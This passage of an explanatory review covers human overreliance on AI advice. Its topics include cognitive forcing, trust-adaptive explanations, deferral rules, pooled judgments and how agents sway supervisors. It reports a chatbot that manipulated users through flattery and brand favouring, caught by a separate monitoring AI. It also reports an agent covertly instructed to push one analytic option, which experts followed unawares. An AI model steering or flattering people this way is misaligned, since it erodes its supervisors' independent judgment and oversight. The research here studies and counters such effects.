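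Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing steps in this experiment also made people follow the AI less when it was right. Suppose the reviewer who follows 65 of the system's 150 wrong answers and overturns 85 of its 850 right ones starts using such a step. If the reviewer then follows a fifth fewer wrong answers, the insurer gains 13 correct decisions. But if the share of right answers that the reviewer overturns also rises from 10% to 12%, the insurer loses 17, and the total number of correct decisions falls from 850 to 846.

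A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 claims also adds up to more than eight hours. If an error takes 40 minutes to correct, the wait must prevent at least 13 more errors than it introduces to save time overall. The reviewer could read the file while waiting, which would reduce the time lost and is probably the best use of the delay.

The people who benefit most may be those who need help least. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, a personality trait that means being willing to make a mental effort when it isn't required. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which such people also made better decisions with AI support in general. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear sign that the trait affected how much people benefited from highlighted routes in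 large mazes.

Designers can also try to make people think by holding back part of an explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments in which people looked for the shortest path through a network (264 people) or corrected spelling and grammar (210 people). Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. This is consistent with people overrelying less when checking takes less effort, since they can quickly check a proposed path or a corrected sentence if they can see all of it.

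### What kind of question to ask

Many AI systems present a plan before producing a long piece of work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about such plans with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks, such as summarizing product reviews. Before reviewing the AI's draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth received no questions.

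Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Asking both kinds of question didn't help further and may have been worse. Yet people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so their preferences were again a poor guide to what worked. Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who tried both kinds.

Asking about assumptions may have worked better than imagining a different plan because the usual fault in a plan is a misunderstanding of the task. For example, a claims system might plan to compare the repair bill with the average for that model of car, assuming that all the damage came from one accident. A reviewer who is asked about that assumption can look up whether it is true. Imagining a different plan takes effort and may leave the mistake in the current one uncorrected. This explanation is a guess, and the result may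 not carry over from writing to decisions with a single right answer.

Forcing can also fail altogether, as it did in an experiment on mental health emergencies (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026). In it, 373 people judged the risk of violence with advice from a biased AI. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the effect of that advice, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, according to a summary by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues in *AI Watchdog* (2026).

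One possible reason is that people had little to check the advice against. In the meal experiment, participants could compare the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph, but nobody can verify from a description of a patient that the patient will become violent. A forcing step may get people to think longer, but without such evidence they may only find more reasons to agree with the AI.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment suggests that a timely warning can work without forcing people to respond to it. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. People followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time without a monitor, and 53.7% of the time when a separate AI monitored the conversation and warned them as the steering happened. When people also had to write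 a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not clearly different from either of the others.

Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment does not prove that the written response made the warning less effective, but it gives no reason to add a written response either. Most people never identified a manipulative message themselves, even in the group whose decisions improved, so an insurer that tested warnings by asking reviewers what they had noticed could miss a real benefit.

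Frequent interruptions also have risks. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, mentions work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and the problem of "alert fatigue" among physicians. A reviewer who has to write "I have considered the alternatives" 1,000 times will soon start pasting it in. Forcing steps probably work best on the claims where a check is most valuable, such as refusals of urgent treatment.

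### Adapting the help to the person's trust

Giving reasons to consider the AI's advice can help a reviewer who rejects too much good advice, but it can hurt one who accepts everything and needs reasons to doubt. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to give each person the right kind of reason at the right moment.

The participants worked through 30 problems. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each problem, they first decided on their own, then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, and then made a final decision. They immediately learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. The researchers used that rating to choose what help to give on the next problem.

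Doctors' ratings of their trust in the AI predicted their behaviour quite well. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses after first giving a different one, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The doctors always made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so that step alone did not prevent either mistake.

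If trust was below 5, the AI added a short argument for its answer. If trust was above 8, the AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason looked at problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. They added the share of wrong advice that people followed to the share of right advice that they rejected, and called the result "total inappropriate reliance".

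Supporting arguments reduced this sum by 9% to 38% when trust was low, depending on the task and the AI. Counter-arguments reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. The widely quoted "up to 38%" is therefore the best result when trust was low, and the improvement across all disagreements was smaller. Showing supporting arguments every time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate. Using both, each at the appropriate level of trust, worked better than using either alone.

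In a further experiment, a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, helped people answer science questions, with 30 people in each group.

| | Same help throughout | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct, when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected, when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice followed, when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |

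A ten-second pause before people could accept the AI's advice reduced overreliance when their trust was high. When their trust was low, a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not help. That message was also false, so it would have been deceptive even if it had worked.

The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. People who received a supporting argument also had to wait 15 seconds before making their final decision, so the wait may explain part of the benefit. The help could also change how much people trusted the AI later, so the low-trust moments in each group may have involved different kinds of people or problems, even though the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

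A greater obstacle for an insurer is that it would not know its reviewers' trust. Srinivasan and Thomason simply asked for it after every problem. They also tested five ways to estimate it from what had happened so far. One kept a running score:

new estimate = r × result + (1 − r) × old estimate

The result is 1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how quickly the estimate changes. If r is 0.2 and the old estimate is 0.5, one error lowers the estimate to 0.2. Of the other methods, one used the AI's accuracy on the last five problems, one compared its accuracy with the person's, and one weighted each result by the AI's confidence. The fifth was a statistical model that the researchers fitted to 45 earlier sessions.

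All five methods estimated trust poorly. Their estimates had correlations of 0.25 to 0.51 with the trust that people reported, and none had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting either low or high trust. For low trust, a method scores 1 if it finds every low-trust moment and raises no false alarms, and 0.5 if it finds half of those moments and is right half of the times it reports one. An interface that relied on a method scoring 0.5 would often give a reviewer the wrong kind of help, such as arguments for the system's answer when the reviewer already trusts it too much.

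Most of these methods also depend on knowing immediately whether the AI was right, and a claims office rarely knows that. The office could ask reviewers for a rating after every claim, but they may not answer honestly if they think their manager will see it. Srinivasan and Thomason also recommend telling people that the system is tracking their trust, because someone could use the same information to manipulate them.

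High trust is sometimes justified. A rating of 9 out of 10 would be about right for the claims system's payments but far too high for its refusals. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future work compare trust with the system's actual reliability. An insurer that has measured the error rates for payments and refusals could start without knowing how much anyone trusts the system. It could show a counter-argument with every refusal and check whether the wrong refusals its reviewers then catch outnumber the correct ones they overturn.

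## Which cases should go to the person, and with what help?

An insurer can let the system settle some of the 1,000 claims and pass the rest to its reviewer. Researchers call this deferral. The insurer then has to choose which claims to pass on and what to show the reviewer with each one.

### When to defer

The simplest method is selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. A higher threshold makes the answers more reliable but leaves more cases for people. With the corrected scores from the earlier example, the claims system is right on 85% of all claims. It is right on 89.5% of the 800 claims it scores at 82% or higher, and on 94% of the 500 it scores at 94%.

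A threshold on the system's confidence takes no account of how well the person will do. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed an alternative, learning to defer, which trains a model on people's decisions as well as the right answers so that it can predict when the person will do better. Their example is a system that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. It should not pass those cases to a doctor who is even worse at them. If a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased system should defer less often on that group.

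Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule for cases in which every error counts equally:

defer when P(M = Y | x) ≥ the largest P(Y = y | x) over all possible answers y

Here x is the information the system has about the case, Y is the right answer and M is the person's answer. In words, the system should pass a case to the person when the person's answer is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer.

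If asking the person has a drawback, such as the time it takes, the rule subtracts it from the left-hand side. On the 200 claims with the lowest scores, the system is right 67% of the time and the first reviewer in the earlier example is right 80% of the time. If a review takes ten minutes and an error takes 40 minutes to fix, the rule subtracts 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percentage points. The reviewer's 13-point advantage is too small to justify the review. Deferral would be worthwhile if an error were worse than losing about 77 minutes, as a wrong refusal of urgent treatment surely is.

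Developers don't know these probabilities in practice, so they have to estimate them from past decisions. They can train the system first, then compare its confidence with the person's record. But Mozannar and Sontag show that a model of limited capacity can do better if it is trained to concentrate on cases that the person gets wrong. Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. During training, the model gets credit for the right answer on every case, and also for "defer" on cases that the person got right.

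### How people respond to a deferred case

Researchers often evaluate deferral by combining decisions that people and an AI made separately. This assumes that people treat a deferred case as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians and descriptions of real patients who had trouble breathing. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them.

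The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition. For about half the clinicians, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers the conditions for which the researchers had marked the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
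|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. The difference in overall accuracy between 55% and 62% could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. A poor choice of cases cannot explain that increase, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and only about 11% of those were right.

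Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing AI score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Alternatively, the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

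An earlier experiment found that telling people an AI had deferred could help them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether each of 80 photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. An AI had deferred on all 80. People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the photograph and 61.9% when a message added that the AI had deferred. The researchers think the message may have made people concentrate harder.

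Showing people the AI's prediction made them less accurate. The photographs that the AI got wrong were also hard for people, who scored about 50% on them without the prediction and 42% with the prediction alone. People were therefore easiest to mislead on the photographs where the AI was wrong.

In the wildlife study, the AI deferred on the whole photograph, while the clinicians usually saw predictions for some conditions and none for others. When other results are shown, people may take a missing one to mean that nothing is wrong. If a claims system checks the policy and the invoice but defers on the photographs, the screen should probably show that the reviewer needs to examine them, and the insurer should test whether reviewers do.

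### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied deferral and help together. People and an AI judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The researchers treated the majority vote of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer.

The AI split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence, which was fairly well calibrated.

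The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 online workers who judged them without help were right 75.1% of the time individually. Their majority vote, with an average of 5.5 people per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers then used the workers' majority vote for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%.

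| | Other 1,638 sentences | 280 least confident sentences | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,513 right | 169 right | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| AI, with people judging the 280 | 1,513 right (AI) | 200 right (people) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but still improved the total, because they judged only sentences on which they did better than the AI. They made about 1,540 judgments, at 5.5 per sentence, to get about 30 more sentences right, or around 50 judgments for each additional right answer. Using one person per sentence would have helped less. Individuals in a later group without AI help were right on 67.3% of these sentences, which would have brought the total to about 88.7%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain would probably be smaller on new sentences.

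### What to show with a deferred case

Jain and colleagues next compared ten conditions, with about 72 people in each. One group worked without help. The other nine saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict or confidence. One of these nine groups saw an imitation of a debate, with two full arguments for opposite verdicts.

On the 280 deferred sentences, search results with quoted evidence were the only help that clearly improved accuracy. The table compares them with no help and with a fuller display that also included the AI's reasoning and verdict. The 45% figure is calculated from the other figures in its row.

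| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 70% |

Showing people the evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but led people to follow it when it was wrong. This is a particular problem for deferred sentences, because the AI was wrong on 40% of them, compared with 12% of all sentences. A display that works well on ordinary cases may therefore be a poor choice for deferred ones.

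Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance, while showing the verdict alone did no statistically clear harm. Search results without selected quotations made little difference. The debate also made little difference, perhaps because it gave people twice as much text as any other display. All nine displays made people slower.

The success of quoted evidence fits Fok and Weld's theory that help works when it lets people verify the answer. The quotations could also be sound even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Quoted evidence did clearly better than both the debate and the verdict with confidence, but its lead over the other displays in the table could be due to chance.

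People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed the AI too often when it was wrong, even in groups that could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their judgments were right. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment, however, higher pay had reduced overreliance.

To find out how much evidence could add to deferral, the researchers collected more judgments from 264 people who saw search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. This brought accuracy across all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help.

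Some of those two points may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The third wave of experiments supports this, since people from the same pool were right on 74.1% of the deferred sentences without any help, up from 67.3%. Showing them evidence no longer clearly changed their accuracy, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

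Deferral itself still worked in the third wave. The total was 90.3% when practised people judged the deferred sentences without help, 90.5% when they saw evidence and 88.9% when they saw the fullest display. So an insurer could start by showing the invoice and the relevant clause with each deferred claim, but not the system's recommendation. It would need to repeat the test once its reviewers had gained experience, because help that is useful to new reviewers may only slow down experienced ones.

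### Pooling independent judgments

An organisation can ask a person and the AI to judge each case separately and combine their answers, instead of choosing between them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a simple way to do this, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

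The researchers simulated this method with ten existing sets of data, containing over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points on average. If the three judgments are independent and both people are equally accurate, its accuracy is:

p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

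Here p is the chance that a person is right and a is the chance that the AI is right. The terms cover cases that the first person and the AI both get right, cases that only the first person gets right, and cases that only the AI gets right. In the last two kinds of case, the second person must also be right. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and the system is right 85% of the time, the formula gives 91.2%, or 912 correct claims.

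Real judgments are not independent, because a claim that misleads one reviewer will often mislead another. In the ten datasets, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. By contrast, people who received AI advice directly switched to right advice only 34% of the time but resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. Pooling did better because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

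These rates make pooling look less useful for the insurer. In the earlier example where the reviewer and the system share 60 errors, both are right on 710 claims, only the system is right on 140, and only the reviewer is right on 90. A second reviewer who behaved like the people in the datasets would settle about 99 of the 140 and 42 of the 90 correctly, bringing the total number of correct decisions to about 852. By the same method, direct advice would give about 830. Pooling would therefore do better than advice but barely better than the system alone, which gets 850 right, and it would require 1,230 human decisions. The rates come from other tasks, so the insurer would need to measure its own.

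Pooling makes more sense where several people already judge each case. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that replacing one of three human voters with an AI reduced the number of human decisions by 28% to 44% and improved accuracy by up to ten points. An organisation can also limit the extra work to one kind of disagreement. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, doctors read the scans without seeing the AI's opinion. Senior doctors then reviewed only the scans that the AI had flagged but the first doctors had cleared.

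More complicated questions need a different way of combining answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the Max Planck Society's summary, used 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors. Five language models also listed their five most likely diagnoses for each case. The researchers gave different names for the same disease a common code, then scored each diagnosis by its place in a list, with first place counting fully, second place half, third place a third, and so on. They also gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate on a separate set of cases.

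Groups of doctors and models generally did better than doctors or models alone. Adding even one doctor could improve a group of five models, although the five models alone were more accurate than 85% of the doctors. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor included it in 30% to 38% of cases. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and newer ones may make fewer errors that doctors can correct. The cases were also written summaries, so doctors could not notice anything about the patient that nobody had recorded.

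### Where deferral can go wrong

Deferral by confidence misses the errors that the system makes with high confidence. In the fact-checking study, the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and nobody checked about 125 of these because they scored above the confidence threshold. If the claims system defers on its 200 lowest-scoring claims, 84 of its 150 errors are among the other 800, so even a perfect reviewer could raise the number of correct claims only to 916 out of 1,000. Pooling avoids this problem because a person judges every case, but that also takes more human work.

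The insurer can reduce the danger by sending some claims, such as all refusals of urgent treatment, to the reviewer whatever their score. It can also have the reviewer check a random sample of the claims the system settled. A sample of 80 from the 800 would contain about eight errors. Checking it would leave most of the errors uncorrected, but it would show the insurer roughly how common they are.

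Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women in Germany's breast screening programme whose doctors could choose to use an AI. The AI tagged scans that looked clearly normal and warned doctors when they cleared a scan it had rated highly suspicious. After adjustment for differences between the groups, doctors found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. They did not call back more women for further tests when they used the AI. Because the doctors chose when to use it, the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial.

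The doctors still read the scans tagged as normal. Among about 155,000 such scans in the AI group, they found 20 cancers that full automation would have missed. The warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers estimate that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%. Leaving confident answers unchecked can therefore be reasonable, but somebody has to decide that the missed cases are acceptable.

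Deferral also removes the easy cases from the reviewer's work, so the remaining cases take longer on average. In the German study, doctors spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Removing the scans tagged as normal would have cut the number of scans in the AI group by 59%, but the reading time by only about 46%. An insurer that cut its reviewers' hours in proportion to the drop in claims would leave them too little time for each remaining claim.

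A reviewer who sees only difficult claims may become more careful, as the people looking at wildlife photographs seemed to, or may tire sooner. They may also lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like. The German doctors read both easy and difficult scans, and the other experiments were short, so these studies give little idea of how well people would stay alert after months of difficult cases.

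The rule for deferral also assumes that the person's accuracy stays the same. Madras and colleagues treat the person as fixed, and Mozannar and Sontag's method learns from a sample of past decisions. But the fact-checkers improved by about seven points with practice, and the clinicians missed more treatments when the AI deferred. A developer should therefore estimate the reviewer's accuracy from claims that the AI deferred to the reviewer, and repeat the estimate from time to time.

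An update to the system can make the old threshold harmful. In the worst case for the update described earlier, the scores stay the same, all 50 errors it fixes are among the 200 claims with the lowest scores, and all 30 it introduces are among the other 800. The system would now be right on 184 of the 200 claims it passes to the reviewer, who is right on only 160. The total number right with deferral falls from 876 to 846, although the system has improved and would get 870 right by itself.

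A real update would probably be less perverse, but the insurer can't tell without checking. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of screening studies, lists each threshold beside the software version that used it. One study in the review used a cut-off of 3 on one product to exclude about half of the scans, and another used a cut-off of 53.4 on a different product. A cut-off can't be carried over to another scale, and even on the same product it may select different cases after an update. Before relying on the threshold again, the insurer should compare the new version's answers with blind judgments from its reviewers on claims both above and below it.

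## How should an AI agent behave so that its supervisor can still decide?

So far the reviewer has judged one answer on each claim, either pay or refuse. An AI agent carries out a whole task in many steps, such as opening files, running calculations and sending messages. An insurer could ask one to read each flood claim, find the relevant clause, estimate the loss and write to the customer. The reviewer would become the agent's supervisor and would mostly see finished letters.

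An agent makes many small choices in getting from the file to the letter, and no instruction covers all of them. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's price against the website and has the agent buy the tickets, but then has to pay a surcharge at the door because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The price was right for the request as written, but the teacher hadn't said where the children lived, so a more capable agent could make the same mistake.

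A small chance of a mismatch on each choice adds up. If an agent makes ten such choices on a claim, and each has a 95% chance of matching what the reviewer would have wanted, the chance that all ten match is only about 60% (0.95 to the power of ten, if the choices are independent).

The supervisor may not be able to see any of this in the finished product. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which agents made deals for people. People with the weaker model got clearly worse prices, but they rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model did (4.06 compared with 4.05).

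### Anthropic's trial of judgment calls

According to Anthropic's research on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, users decide what to build and leave the agent to decide how. But choices about how to do the work can determine its conclusion. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of who makes those choices.

Fifty practitioners of causal inference (statistical methods for estimating what a programme or treatment causes) worked with Claude Code for about an hour. They analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative, estimated how much an advisory programme had raised productivity, and recommended whether to extend or end the programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions the task involved and the two options for each.

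| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their results, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much their results changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only those enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
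| What to recommend | End the programme | Extend it |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had a hidden instruction to argue for that option honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. No participant suspected this, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial.

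On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. On average, an option was therefore 72 percentage points more popular when the coin flip made it the agent's choice (86% instead of 14%). If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of these decisions, and participants would have made the other 28% the same way regardless.

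Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 points more often than when it agreed. This estimate probably rests on a few dozen cases at most, because the agent gave its view first on 77% of the roughly 200 decisions. Research experience, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent influenced people.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a weaker effect, shifting recommendations by 17 points (p = 0.069). The agent's lean also made people 23 points more likely to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate (p = 0.110). Neither result was statistically significant, so either could be due to chance.

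The agent may still have influenced the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 50 people. Earlier decisions about how to measure productivity and which farms to count often determine whether the programme looks worthwhile.

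Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. This is only limited evidence of blind deference, because people justifying a choice usually give the reason without saying where they heard it, and some participants may have repeated an argument because it convinced them. The finding does show that a written justification is poor evidence of independent judgment, which matters to any organisation that relies on a person's signature.

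Work done with the agent was also faster and better. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of analyses done with it and 55% of those done without it, and the median times were 65 and 90 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. This comparison is weaker than the randomised part of the trial, because the people who worked without the agent had chosen not to use it and may have differed in other ways. But the gap is large enough that telling experts to stop using agents would be a poor response.

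The trial had other limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The trial tested only one task, and the participants knew the methods but not farming, so they had little reason to care which measure of yield the cooperative used. An agent instructed to take a side may also be more persuasive than an ordinary one. But ordinary agents also favor some options. When the researchers ran the agent without instructions to take a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

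### Overreliance when no answer is correct

Overreliance means following an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Here both options were defensible, so the participants' decisions don't fit the four outcomes used earlier for the claims reviewer. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore measured the agent's influence, which doesn't require knowing a right answer. They randomly varied which option the agent leaned toward and counted how often the person's choice changed with it.

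A large influence is not necessarily bad. If both options are reasonable, a busy expert loses no accuracy by taking the one suggested. The harm comes from what other people assume about the decision, and from many decisions being shifted in the same direction.

Suppose that 100 of the insurer's 1,000 claims are for kitchens damaged by burst pipes, and the policy promises a "reasonable" repair. The insurer could replace only the ruined cupboards, or replace all of them so they match, which costs 2,000 euros more. Reviewers working alone would choose each option half the time. If the agent always favours the cheaper repair and the reviewers follow it as often as the analysts did, 86 customers get the cheaper repair instead of 50. Those 36 additional cheaper repairs save the insurer 72,000 euros at the customers' expense, though nobody chose this policy. A colleague checking the files would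 find no errors, because each settlement is defensible.

The same thing could happen across a whole profession. If many teams use one model with the same preferences, their agreement may look like independent confirmation when it mostly reflects the model. But agents don't always agree. Ciprian's *150 Claude Code Agents Got the Same Data. They Produced Different Results* describes an experiment by Gao and Xiao in which 150 agents with identical data and instructions reached substantially different results because they made different but reasonable choices of method. A supervisor who sees only one run cannot tell whether a second run would reach the same conclusion.

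### Conduct that would help

The trial suggests several ways for an agent to leave more of the decision with its supervisor. The table applies them to the kitchen claim. "Tested" means that someone has measured the effect on the people supervising, not just shown that an agent can follow the instruction.

| What the agent does | On the kitchen claim | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the person's view first | Asks whether the cupboards should match before suggesting a repair | Tested for single answers, only proposed for agents' judgment calls |
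| Gives the best case for each option | Gives one good reason for each repair | Only proposed for judgment calls |
| Marks its judgment calls | Notes that it chose the cheaper repair and that the policy allows both | Partly tested, in two small experiments |
| States what it did not do or check | Reports that it could not open the plumber's invoice | Developers test whether models do it, but the benefit to supervisors is untested |
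| Asks before irreversible steps | Holds the letter until the reviewer approves it | Only proposed |

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest, among other changes, that the agent ask for the person's view first. They note that many participants probably had no opinion yet when the agent gave its own. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, deciding first was one of three steps that together reduced overreliance. But the analysts often abandoned their side when the agent disagreed, so asking for a view and then arguing against it may not achieve much. The agent would probably help more if it withheld its preference until the person had given a reason.

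The agent should also ask its supervisor for each decision only once. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analysed conversations from a randomised trial in which people thought about their careers with either a chatbot or a written survey. Those who used the chatbot ended the trial less committed to their plans and more doubtful than those who used the survey. The survey asked for each decision once, while the chatbot asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. The link between pressing and doubt is only a correlation, and people who already had more doubts would hesitate more and so be pressed more.

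The agent has to make the case for both options without being asked. Claude Code rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and on 39% of the decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Making both cases may not help much, since two full arguments made little difference to the fact-checkers in Google DeepMind's study, which used questions with right answers. They had a lot to read, so one sentence for each option might work better, but nobody has compared short and full arguments on judgment calls.

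The evidence is best for marking judgment calls. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 48 novice analysts what they believed about two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Participants then saw an AI agent's analysis and gave their belief again. For one question, they saw a single analysis, which the researchers had picked because its result was the highest or lowest of nine defensible ones. For the other, they saw three or all nine of the analyses side by side, with the choices behind each. The researchers measured deference by the weight people gave the displayed result:

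weight of advice = (final belief − first belief) ÷ (displayed result − first belief)

The weight someone gives a result is the share of the distance they move toward it, so a person who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 has given it a weight of 0.6. When people saw several analyses, they gave extreme results about 0.28 less weight, and their beliefs moved closer to the middle of the nine results. They also took 138 seconds longer and found the task more demanding. Showing nine analyses had no clear advantage over showing three.

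People who saw only one analysis rarely thought of specific alternatives themselves, so a general instruction to "consider other approaches" would probably help little. The size of the benefit from showing alternatives is less certain, because an ordinary agent would not always produce the most extreme result. Experts had also worked out the alternatives in advance, and an agent listing its own could leave out the one that matters.

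Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tried something similar while the agent was still working. Their side panel, Sidecar, lists decisions the agent has made without being told to. Sixteen people built a web application or made a video with and without it. The panel helped them notice things they had never specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. Their mental workload also rose, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. These findings are mostly self-reported and don't show that the finished work was better.

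### What developers ask for and measure

Developers already ask for some of this conduct. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its public description of intended model behaviour around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It treats faithfulness as the foundation, and a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what they want. It reasons that more capable models need judgment for situations the instructions don't cover.

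Judgment calls arise in those situations. The agent in Anthropic's trial made an honest case for each option it favoured, and participants often gave it no instruction to follow. It could have been very honest and still made most of the decisions in the analysis itself. Respect for human agency would have to mean something more specific, such as telling the supervisor that there is a choice to make.

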